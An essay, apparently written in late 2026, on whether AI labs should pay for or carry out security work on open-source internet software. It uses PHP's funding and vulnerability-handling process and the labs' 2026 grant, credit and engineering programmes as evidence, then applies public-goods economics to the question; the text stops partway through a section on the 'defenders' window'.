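# Whether AI labs should help harden core internet infrastructure

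## Core internet software and the people who maintain it

Most of the software that runs the internet is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change its code. The teams that maintain it are small and often unpaid, and AI models now find security flaws in it faster than those teams can fix them. Should AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models, pay for or carry out security work on software they do not own?

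Hardening software means making it more difficult to attack by fixing flaws, adding tests or removing whole classes of error. How much good a lab could do depends on what is in short supply, so it helps to know what the software is, who may change it and how flaws get fixed.

### One page request

Suppose someone opens a post on a blog that runs on WordPress, a widely used program for publishing websites. The request reaches a server as small packets of data. The operating-system kernel, which controls the machine's hardware and shares it among other programs, handles them first. That kernel is usually Linux. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026), part of an ongoing survey of web technology, reports that Linux ran 61.7% of the sites whose operating system the survey could identify in July.

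The kernel hands the request to a web server, which works out what should answer it. The two best-known open-source web servers, Nginx and Apache, are used by 31.5% and 23.1% of sites, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of web servers* (2026). Because the address begins with https, the browser has encrypted the request, and the web server uses a cryptographic library, often OpenSSL, to prove the site's identity and decrypt it. The server then passes the request to a language runtime, which executes code written in a particular programming language. The PHP runtime executes WordPress's code, which fetches the text of the post from a database and assembles the page. The page then travels back through the same layers.

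Each of these is a separate project with its own people and rules. Robertson (2026), in *Why pay for free software?*, notes that a customer who picks a web host has also picked most of the stack. The customer can do little about a flaw further down. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws, one of which could give an attacker control on some Apache servers before any of the site's own code had run. Core internet infrastructure includes widely shared software of this kind and package registries, the public stores from which programmers download ready-made components.

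PHP is a good case to follow in detail because it has an unusually open record of its people and money. The common claim that it runs about 70% of websites rests on W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026), which in August reported PHP on 70.2% of the sites whose language the survey could identify. The share among the remaining sites is unknown.

### Who decides, and who pays

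Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only a maintainer has the authority to accept it. In Linux, as Robertson describes it, maintainers of each part of the kernel accept changes and pass them upward through a "chain of trust", and a single person can merge them into the main version. Companies that sell products built on Linux employ many kernel developers. Other projects rely on a non-profit foundation to hold money or legal duties for them, as the Apache web server does with the Apache Software Foundation.

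The PHP project votes on changes to the language and to its policies. Each change starts as a written proposal called a Request for Comments, and a recent one on PHP's wiki needed a two-thirds majority to pass. A separate security team of volunteers and paid developers handles security flaws.

In May 2021 Joe Watkins, a PHP contributor, warned that the project would lack the expertise to continue at its current pace if "as few as two people" moved on to something else. One of the two, Nikita Popov, soon cut back his PHP work to join another project. Ten companies that depended on PHP then set up the PHP Foundation to pay for its development (FOSS Force, *Why PHP Is Getting a Foundation and Why That Matters*, 2021). The accounts that the PHP Foundation (2026) published in May show how much development the money has paid for since.

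| Period | Donated | Received after fees | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | $712,484 | $622,211 | $133,285 |
| 2023 | $478,767 | $418,669 | $275,181 |
| 2024 | $683,550 | $600,440 | $635,487 |
| 2025 | $730,534 | $645,191 | $784,376 |

The PHP Foundation deliberately overspent by about $139,000 in 2025 to keep its developers while it looked for more sponsors. It had eleven developers on contract, some full-time and some part-time. Even if all of that year's spending had gone to them, they would have averaged about $71,000 each. They wrote roughly 42% of the year's changes to PHP's core, counting every change equally regardless of size. Some parts of the project depend on a single contractor. For example, one man wrote 95% of the changes to the tool that builds PHP for Windows.

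The income is just as concentrated. The public ledger on Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page lists $762,500 since December 2021 from Automattic, a company whose business is WordPress, and $476,670 from JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has given about $214,000 since 2024. The number of sponsors fell substantially in 2025, to 536, but the total they gave rose.

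In October 2026 Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said she was its only full-time employee, working with 14 mostly part-time contractors. Board members are unpaid. In Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, she called PHP "incredibly under-funded" given how heavily companies and governments rely on it. The accounts support her claim, though a director who has to raise the money can be expected to make it.

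Donors do not get a vote. The Foundation says it has no control over decisions about the language, and Robertson, who once chose which open-source projects the hosting company GoDaddy would fund, found no evidence that a sponsor had bought a decision anywhere in the stack under WordPress. A lab that gave to PHP would be paying for developers' time, and the project's maintainers would still decide whether to accept the resulting changes.

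### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Securing a server against a vulnerability takes six steps, and no single party does or pays for all of them.

Anyone who looks for vulnerabilities may find them, including volunteers, security firms, AI labs and attackers. In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid the security firm Quarkslab for two months of work on PHP's first outside audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited what the auditors could cover.

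The finder then reports the flaw privately. PHP's instructions direct finders to a form on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, where reports stay private until the team publishes them. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the details come out only when a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. Maintainers can easily break it by accident. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a public code change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" itself discloses the flaw. The guide covers the thousands of add-on packages written in PHP as well as large projects, and its template for a first reply includes the line "I maintain this project in my spare time."

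Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. The maintainer has to work out who could trigger it, what an attacker would gain and which versions are affected, and then reproduce it. Reproducing it is risky because the demonstration code comes from a stranger and the maintainer's computer holds the keys for publishing new versions. The guide therefore tells maintainers to run such code only in an isolated environment. PHP's security team reproduces reports on Linux, macOS, Windows and any other platform a case requires. Volunteers do part of this work, and the Foundation pays for the rest.

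Next someone writes a patch, a change to the code that fixes the flaw. This may take an afternoon for a small package, but it can take far longer in PHP's core. While fixing a problem that Quarkslab had reported in the 2024 audit, a developer on contract to the Foundation saw signs of another, in the way PHP behaves when a request runs out of memory. The security team drew up several competing fixes, but each would break existing programs, open a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work stalled and restarted over months.

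The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to both the decision process and a lack of resources. The fix became the top priority only in August 2026, when outside researchers demonstrated a takeover and the Foundation paid several people to work on it full-time. Money mattered, but it would not have removed the consensus rule, which the team has since begun to replace with majority decisions.

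To release a security fix, the maintainer first merges the patch, then publishes the new version and, within minutes or hours, issues an advisory that tells users which versions are unsafe. A longer gap helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code and work out the flaw before users are warned. Most serious flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. PHP's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers since 2019, but projects that request one through GitHub currently wait weeks, according to the guide.

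A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and the project that wrote it cannot do that for them. Many servers get PHP through a Linux distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, whose staff must first repackage the fix. GitLab (2026), in a guide for its customers, found one Red Hat package of PHP still without a fix the day after the October release. Sites on shared hosting must wait for the hosting company to install it. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes patching at one such company, which has 5,000 servers and more than six million websites. Eight of the fifteen PHP versions it offers were so old that no official fix existed, so its engineers wrote their own. The operator must do all the work of this last step, whether it is a large hosting company or one person with a blog.

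In 2026 the first of these steps became easy, while people still did most of the work in the later ones. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but a false report still takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team closed 106 reports between July and mid-October and published 15 vulnerabilities. It also uses a model in the later steps, to test whether a claimed attack works and to group reports that share a cause. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who was sceptical at first, considers some AI-written patches "pretty good", though Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, a partner in the Anthropic project he was announcing. At PHP, a person still tries to reproduce every report before the reporter hears back, sets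 the severity, and writes or reviews every patch. Some of that is the team's own choice, and a project with looser rules could automate more of the work.

### The forms help can take

The simplest form of support is a donation or grant, which a foundation can spend on salaries, audits or whatever else the terms allow. Some of this money already comes from AI labs. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a pool of grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four other companies, which Alpha-Omega, the foundation's project for funding open-source security, helps manage. The PHP Foundation received one of those grants.

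Usage credits let people use a lab's models for free, up to a set amount at list prices. They can pay for a scan of a large code base but not for someone to read the results, and they probably cost the lab less than their stated value.

Model access is permission to use a model that the lab does not offer to everyone. A project cannot simply buy such access, and for triage it can matter more than credits, because ordinary models often refuse to work on an exploit even when the user is trying to confirm a report. PHP's security team has Daybreak Red, which OpenAI restricts to approved defenders, and earlier in the year it had Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Daubois says the Mythos access came mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega and credits the Foundation with making such arrangements possible, but a lone maintainer with no foundation has no such contacts.

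A lab can also provide engineers by lending its own staff, hiring a security firm or paying for a post inside the project. PHP's grant went largely on a post. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced that it was paying Volker Dusch, a long-standing PHP developer, to work full-time for six months on finding flaws and helping maintainers deal with reports. In September the same grant brought in a second developer, for a short term, to fix weaknesses that don't meet the project's definition of a vulnerability. The PHP Foundation's *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026) explains that each such fix prevents future reports that someone would have to triage.

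A finished patch is a fix that arrives ready for review. The maintainer doesn't have to write it but still has to judge whether it is right, which was the harder part of PHP's memory problem. Finished patches work best on simple, repeated mistakes. In one case that Dusch describes in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a single correction to a shared template fixed the same weakness in about 200 code repositories.

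Shared tools save projects from each having to build their own. Dusch and his counterparts for other languages are working with Alpha-Omega on one called Scrutineer. It runs AI scans in isolated environments, returns results in a standard form, and lets people with access to a restricted model scan projects for those without it. Tools can also help at the installation step, which the other forms of help barely affect. Composer, which installs PHP packages, now refuses by default to select any version that a published advisory lists as unsafe. This protects sites from flawed add-ons, but operators still have to update PHP itself.

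## What AI labs have contributed since 2025

AI labs made most of their announced commitments to open-source security in 2026. The sums grew from $1.5 million in January to $1 billion in September. The January money was cash that a foundation could spend on wages, but the September figure was mostly subsidised use of OpenAI's own models. Open-source projects compete with water utilities and local banks for that subsidy.

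### Grants to foundations

In January Anthropic agreed to give $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python programming language. The foundation promised to emphasize security, both in Python's core code and in PyPI, the registry from which programmers install Python packages. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that the gift will also support the foundation's ordinary work, including paid developer posts, community grants and running PyPI. The foundation had withdrawn an application for a US National Science Foundation grant the previous October. Anthropic's gift averages $750,000 a year, close to the PHP Foundation's total spending in 2025.

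The largest cash contribution followed in March. *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding* (2026) lists seven contributors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Alpha-Omega manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that is also part of the Linux Foundation.

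That announcement gives only AWS's share, $2.5 million, so the others must be inferred. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) count five donors in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, treating GitHub as part of Microsoft and Google DeepMind as part of Google. An equal split among five comes to exactly $2.5 million each. In April, Anthropic reported giving the same amount to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. The shares were therefore likely equal, and the donation Anthropic reported in April is probably the same one it made in March.

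AWS says the investing companies work with maintainers and others to direct funds to the most critical projects, which gives the companies some influence over where the money goes. Some grants are short. Alpha-Omega's grant to the PHP Foundation pays for a six-month post, and the job includes planning how the work will continue after the money runs out. The Drupal Association, which supports a publishing program written in PHP, received a similar grant. Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's own announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He put more weight on OpenSSF's ability to help maintainers triage AI-generated reports.

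### Project Glasswing

Anthropic next contributed cash and access to a model it had decided not to release, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would use the model for defence.

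Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this whole group. Ten of the eleven partners were large companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the other was the Linux Foundation. Participants could scan their own products as well as open-source code, so the credits were not reserved for open source. The credits covered the preview period, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

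Anthropic's cash contribution came to $4 million, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic presented the Apache gift as a way to help maintainers respond to the new security threat, but a day later the foundation used it to start a broader Responsible AI Initiative (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). The initiative will run for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million, and Alpha-Omega has added $250,000. It gives the foundation's security and tooling teams access to AI models, but it also supports Apache projects used in AI systems and pays for conference sessions, hackathons and possibly travel, so some of the money will go to things that have little to do with hardening.

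In February, OpenAI had pledged $10 million in credits for its API, the interface through which other programs use its models. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after the Glasswing announcement, named the first four recipients, all security companies. Socket and Semgrep check the software components that other programs depend on, while Calif and Trail of Bits employ people who look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI wanted further applicants with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, which suits security firms better than volunteer maintainers.

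In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attached no new money or credits to the expansion. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This approach favours widely used software, but a tiny project may be unable to meet the security requirements even if much of the internet depends on it. Anthropic also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and deploying patches.

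### Patch the Planet

On 22 June 2026 OpenAI began paying for engineers to help software projects deal with security flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) names Trail of Bits as the main partner. Calif helps search for flaws, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, helps with triage and disclosure. OpenAI covers the cost for the projects, according to HackerOne's *Patch the Planet*, but it gave no dollar figure at the launch.

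The first participants included Python and Go, the file-transfer program cURL, the Python library pyca/cryptography, the software-signing project Sigstore and the web server freenginx. More than 30 projects had committed to take part by launch day, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), and Trail of Bits later listed 72 codebases under review.

Each engagement starts with the maintainers explaining what they want examined and how they prefer to receive fixes. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a week on the code, using OpenAI's models to look for flaws. The engineer reproduces the suspected flaws, removes duplicates, checks the rest against the project's own definition of a security problem, and corrects their severity ratings before sending a report to the maintainers. The engineer also writes patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept and how to handle disclosure.

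The project also gets six months of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium subscription, plus API credits and conditional access to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for scanning code. Engineers leave the maintainers with reusable testing tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, built a full set of fuzzing tests for the compression library zlib in under a day. Trail of Bits estimated that this would take at least several weeks by hand. The firm's engineers also built a system that uses old CVEs to search other code for the same mistakes.

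The amount of labour is modest compared with the credit pledges. Trail of Bits put 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, on the opening five-day sprint, according to the press report *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. That is 125 working days, or a little over half a year of one person's work. If each of the 72 codebases gets the standard week, the total is about a year and a half. But the engineers are experienced, and they are doing the triage that maintainers are short of. Trail of Bits cleared dozens of engineers' schedules for the work (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026) and plans to continue long-term, with funding from OpenAI and unmetered use of its models.

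The maintainers quoted on Trail of Bits' website were pleased, though the firm chose the quotes. Several said the reports were far better than the AI-generated ones they usually get. One also said of the findings, "It will take us a while to get through them all", so even well-checked reports can leave a project with work to do after the engineer has gone.

PHP joined in the summer, after the PHP Foundation arranged its entry. Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported the critical memory flaw on 11 August. According to the PHP Foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Trail of Bits has since started auditing PHP too.

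### Credits on a larger scale

On 21 August, Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in Claude credits, this time entirely for open source (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The credits go to organisations that help maintainers secure their software. Anthropic wants them to patch existing vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, and try more ambitious changes that would protect software against whole classes of attack. It planned to start with a few large pilot grants and had not yet named the recipients.

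OpenAI made a much bigger commitment on 3 September. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) put $1 billion into subsidised use of OpenAI's security models and products, training, technical support and partnerships, which the company hopes recipients will use within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as credits, access and training rather than cash. Open-source maintainers are eligible, along with water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, small banks and non-profits, but OpenAI did not set aside a share for maintainers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access to a model.

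On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software. Through its open-source part, OSS Scanner, maintainers of critical projects can apply for free, regular scans of their code by Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic started the service because it had too few people to review what its models were finding. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities the models had found.

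OSS Scanner avoids this shortage by sending findings straight to the maintainers without human review. A project that signs up gets more reports sooner but must triage them itself, whereas under Patch the Planet an engineer paid by OpenAI triages them first. The better option for a project probably depends on how many people it has. A language foundation with paid security staff could make good use of a free scan that would overwhelm a lone volunteer.

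According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after its own staff report them, instead of 90, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. It will allow 45 days for other flaws, and negotiate longer periods where a fix is hard to deploy or requires a change to an internet standard. In return, Anthropic includes a patch or temporary workaround where it can, and agrees on a workable rate with maintainers before sending a large batch. The new deadlines do not cover OSS Scanner's findings.

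### Google's tools and the missing names

Google has also contributed engineering through two Google DeepMind AI systems, Big Sleep, which looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which writes patches for them. Google vice-presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn report that the systems have helped protect Google's own software, including the Chrome browser. Much of Chrome's code is open source, so other browsers built on it benefit too. Google has also invited open-source projects to register interest in Sec-Gemini, a research project on AI for security. It has not given a monetary value for any of these contributions, and its March statement does not include the number of flaws that Big Sleep and CodeMender fixed in other people's software.

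Microsoft's documented contributions are mainly funding. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both contributed to the March pool, and Microsoft, Google and AWS had already been funding Alpha-Omega for four years. Anthropic and OpenAI joined them only in 2026.

Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs are not among Glasswing's launch partners or the Alpha-Omega backers that the Linux Foundation listed in March. This is weak evidence that they have given nothing, since they may help in ways that don't appear on such lists, for instance by employing people who work on Linux.

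### What web servers and operating systems received

The labs have helped the web servers less directly than it seems from the headline figures. Freenginx, the only web server among the first Patch the Planet projects that OpenAI named, is a separate version of Nginx that a former core Nginx developer started in 2024. Nginx itself runs almost a third of websites. The two share a good deal of older code, so a flaw found in one may exist in the other, but each project has to accept and release its own fix.

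Anthropic and Alpha-Omega both gave money to the Apache Software Foundation, but neither reserved any of it for the Apache web server. The web server project has to share the money with the foundation's other projects, many of which handle data for AI systems and fit the new initiative's purpose more closely.

For operating systems, AI labs have mostly contributed vulnerability reports, some with working exploits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to examine more than 30 million lines of Linux kernel code, and it built 24 exploits that raise an ordinary user's privileges. Anthropic had already reported a set of Linux flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A working exploit shows maintainers that a flaw is real, but someone still has to write and test the fix.

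Anthropic reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. OpenAI reported a 23-year-old flaw in the same system. OpenAI and Calif also reported flaws in FreeBSD, a related system, including several that could give an attacker full control.

A 2025 grant from Alpha-Omega also helped the FreeBSD Foundation move FreeBSD to a newer version of OpenSSL, which OpenSSL's developers will support until 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet joined Alpha-Omega, so among the companies that build leading models, only Google and Microsoft can take some credit.

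### After the PHP emergency

The PHP release of 21 October was a test of how much a lab could help once a dangerous flaw was known. In its *Patch the Planet* statement that day, OpenAI wrote that it had spent two months leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI and partners such as Wiz and Cloudflare did research, gave technical support and prepared protections in advance.

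Two days later Barron made her complaint to Reuters about PHP's funding. She added that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but that the number of contributors had not doubled. News reports from then until early December seem to mention no new cash grant from a lab to PHP or any other open-source project, though a small one could easily have been missed.

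Anthropic's Claude for Open Source Program offers qualifying maintainers and contributors six free months of Claude Ultra, a subscription to its models. In November OpenAI and the network-equipment company Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool for Linux servers that are waiting for a patch. According to Help Net Security's *Hottest cybersecurity open-source tools of the month* (2026), Shirudo loads a small program into the running system, without a restart, to block the specific behaviour that a vulnerability depends on. It is one of the few lab contributions aimed at the period between a patch's release and its installation.

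### Cash, credits and staff time

The table lists the programmes by date. It leaves out Google's tools, which have no launch date or price comparable to the others.

| 2026 | Giver and recipients | Cash | Credits and model access | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | None announced | None announced |
| February | OpenAI to security firms | None announced | $10 million | None announced |
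| March | Seven contributors to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | None announced | None announced |
| April | Anthropic, Project Glasswing: about 50 organisations, then about 150 more | $4 million, of which $2.5 million is probably in the March pool | Up to $100 million | None announced |
| June | OpenAI, Patch the Planet: more than 30 projects at launch | Undisclosed payments to security firms | Six months of ChatGPT Pro and some API credits per project | One engineer for a week per project |
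| August | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund: organisations that help open-source projects | None announced | $35 million | None announced |
| September | OpenAI, Frontline Defenders: utilities, governments, banks, open-source maintainers and others | None announced | Most of $1 billion | Training and technical support, within the same $1 billion |
| October | Anthropic, OSS Scanner: critical open-source projects | None announced | Free scans, no stated value | None announced |

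The cash column totals $15.5 million if Anthropic's April donation was its share of the March pool, and $18 million if it was separate. Both totals include money from Amazon and Microsoft. If the five companies paid equal shares in March, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together gave about $10.5 million on the lower total, enough to fund the PHP Foundation at its 2025 level of spending for about 13 years.

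Adding the credits to this would give a total well over $1.1 billion, but that total would mean very little because the lab sets the list price used to value its own credits. At Glasswing's rates, $100 million pays for a model to read four trillion tokens. If Anthropic had charged half as much, the same reading would count as a gift of $50 million.

Credits also cost a lab less than their stated value as long as it profits on each token, and unused credits cost it nothing. But if the lab has too few chips to serve all its customers, each free scan displaces a paid one, and the real cost is much closer to the list price.

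Credits are worth as much as cash to a recipient only up to the amount it would have spent on that lab's models anyway. A foundation with a large bill for AI tools can use credits to free up money for other things. But a foundation that is short of people cannot pay a maintainer's wages with credits, and using them to find more flaws would take more of the maintainer's time.

Staff time comes closer to replacing wages, because an engineer can do the triage and write the patch. Its value is hard to estimate because it depends on how well the engineer knows the project's code. A week from someone who already knows the code is far more useful than a week from someone who has to learn it first, and under Patch the Planet the engineer's week ends at about the time that learning starts to help.

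## The case that labs should act because shared security is a public good

A lab that helps fix a flaw in Apache or PHP protects itself, its competitors and millions of strangers. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because everyone gets it whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Each beneficiary would rather somebody else paid, so too little of the work gets done. This is known as free riding. The PHP Foundation, for example, has a few hundred sponsors, a tiny fraction of those who depend on PHP.

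The public-good argument justifies only part of the help labs have given. A fix to OpenSSL protects everyone who runs it, but a bank that spends usage credits on scanning its own software gets a benefit it could have bought for itself. Much of the credit in Glasswing and Frontline Defenders can be spent on private work like this, which the argument gives little reason to subsidise.

### When one party will pay for everyone

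In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson shows that a self-interested party will pay for a shared good alone if its own part of the benefit is greater than the full cost. If V is the total benefit, F the fraction that goes to that party, and C the cost, the condition is F × V > C.

Suppose hardening a web server costs $10 million and prevents $200 million in losses, a net gain to the world of $190 million. A lab that gets 2% of the $200 million benefit gains $4 million, so it would lose $6 million by paying for the work and declines. If the lab's own models could do the job with $3 million of computing, the lab would still gain $4 million, so it would pay for the work and come out $1 million ahead.

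If the total benefit is $200 million, a party will act alone at a cost of $10 million only if it receives at least 5% of that benefit. At a cost of $3 million, it needs only 1.5%. The lower cost of providing model use explains a fair part of why labs have been freer with it than with cash, though less so when a lab is short of chips.

A lab that does pay will still stop too early. Suppose a second round of work also costs $3 million and prevents another $100 million in losses. The lab's 2% share is worth $2 million, so it leaves the second round undone, although everyone else would have gained $98 million. Olson expected the member with the largest share to bear a disproportionate part of the burden, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The history of Alpha-Omega fits his prediction. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which run enormous cloud businesses on open-source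 software, were paying for it long before Anthropic and OpenAI.

If the example included ten larger firms, each with 3% of the benefit, or $6 million, none of them would pay the $10 million alone. But if they split it evenly, each would pay $1 million for a $6 million benefit.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
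| 10 | $1 million | $5 million | (none stay out) |
| 9 | $1.1 million | $4.9 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| 1 | $10 million | a loss of $4 million | $6 million |

In every row, staying out beats paying as long as the others keep paying. With only two payers, however, if either drops out the other will stop too, and both lose their $1 million. Self-interest can therefore keep two members paying, but a pool of ten needs its members to commit in advance. The Linux Foundation's March announcement, in which seven contributors declared their money jointly, comes close to such a commitment.

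Nobody knows each lab's real share of the public benefit, and a lab may also get things from this work that free riders can't, such as a good reputation and customers for its security products. Those private gains make a lab more willing to pay than its share alone would suggest, but they probably also push it towards help that carries its brand.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Olson's condition determines whether anyone will contribute, but it also matters how different people's contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of contributions, on only the smallest, or on only the largest. The economist Hal Varian applied this to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

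In his model, each party chooses how much effort x to make, at a cost of c per unit, and gets a value v if the system works. The probability P that the system works rises with the combined effort F, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each party picks the x that maximizes P(F) × v − c × x. The three cases differ only in how individual efforts combine into F.

In the total-effort case, F is the sum of everyone's effort. Varian compares it to a city wall whose strength depends on all the work that went into it. Each party wants to build until the extra safety is no longer worth the cost of more work. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the strongest wall, so it does all the building, and the others free ride because they have no reason to add to the wall.

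The party that ends up securing shared infrastructure may well be the wrong one. Suppose a cloud company gains three times as much as a lab from each improvement in security but has to spend twice as much to achieve it. The cloud company has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, so it does all the work, even though the lab could do it for half the price. Both would be better off if the cloud company paid the lab to do it.

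In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so again a single party builds. Varian reports Hirshleifer's result that an efficient arrangement generally leaves the work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost.

In a weakest-link system, attackers get in wherever protection is weakest. No party gains from doing more than the one that does least, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of security for everyone. When costs differ, adding parties makes such a system less safe, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. The opposite holds in a total-effort system, where security depends on everyone's combined effort, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with very low costs.

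Searching for flaws is close to a best-shot public good, meaning one whose supply depends on the strongest single effort. Once the strongest model has gone through PHP thoroughly, a search with a much weaker one adds little. In spring 2026 the gap between models was wide. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test of whether models can build working exploits, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Anthropic's best public model scored 38.1. A bank or government with money to give could not simply have bought a Mythos search of PHP that April, because Anthropic decided who could use the model.

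The fit is imperfect because repeated searches also add up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial in which a security firm planted 14 flaws in each of several small web applications and ran seven models on them three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, found 86% per run, but it was the only model to find every flaw at least once across the three runs. Neither is the strongest model available, and the trial included nothing from Anthropic. Finding planted flaws in small applications is also very different from finding flaws in a kernel. Still, the results suggest that several cheap searches can partly substitute for one excellent search, so people outside the leading labs can contribute too.

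The best-shot case is a problem for anyone relying on labs to volunteer, because in theory it produces the most free riding, since a second contribution is nearly worthless. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play these games, moving one after another, and found the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under weakest link. Two labs with equally good models each have a reason to let the other go first. At PHP the opposite happened, when OpenAI and Calif both reported the cause of the critical memory flaw on 11 August. The credit for a famous find is private, and that may be enough to overcome the temptation to wait.

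Installing patches is different, because a lab's model, however good, can't make up for an operator who doesn't update. A company network is often only as secure as its weakest link, since one neglected server gives an attacker a way in. A flaw in any one layer of a website may also be enough to let an attacker in. Across the whole internet, installation looks more like millions of separate private decisions, each of which mainly protects the operator's own users.

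### Does this single out the labs?

The definition of a public good does not include who should pay for it. Street lighting is also a public good, and towns pay for it with taxes rather than expecting manufacturers to donate the lamps.

Varian shows that, in the total-effort case, the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply should face a fine equal to the losses a failure causes everyone else. Lawyers call that party the least-cost avoider. He adds that the least-cost avoider doctrine is right only in rather special circumstances, including the total-effort case.

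If each task should go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, different parties should handle different steps of open-source security. Labs can search for vulnerabilities at the lowest cost. A maintainer who has known the code for ten years can probably judge a patch at the lowest cost, and only the operator can install it. The party that does the work also doesn't have to pay for it. A government could hire a lab to scan Nginx, just as it hires a builder to repair a bridge. The public-good argument establishes that somebody should pay and that labs should do much of the searching. Concluding that labs should pay requires another premise, either that they have an obligation to do so or that nobody else will pay in time.

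### The defenders' window

The second premise is that, for a while after a lab builds a much better model, the lab and the people it trusts can find flaws that attackers can't. If they find and fix flaws in the most widely shared code during that period, those flaws will be gone when attackers get an equally good model.

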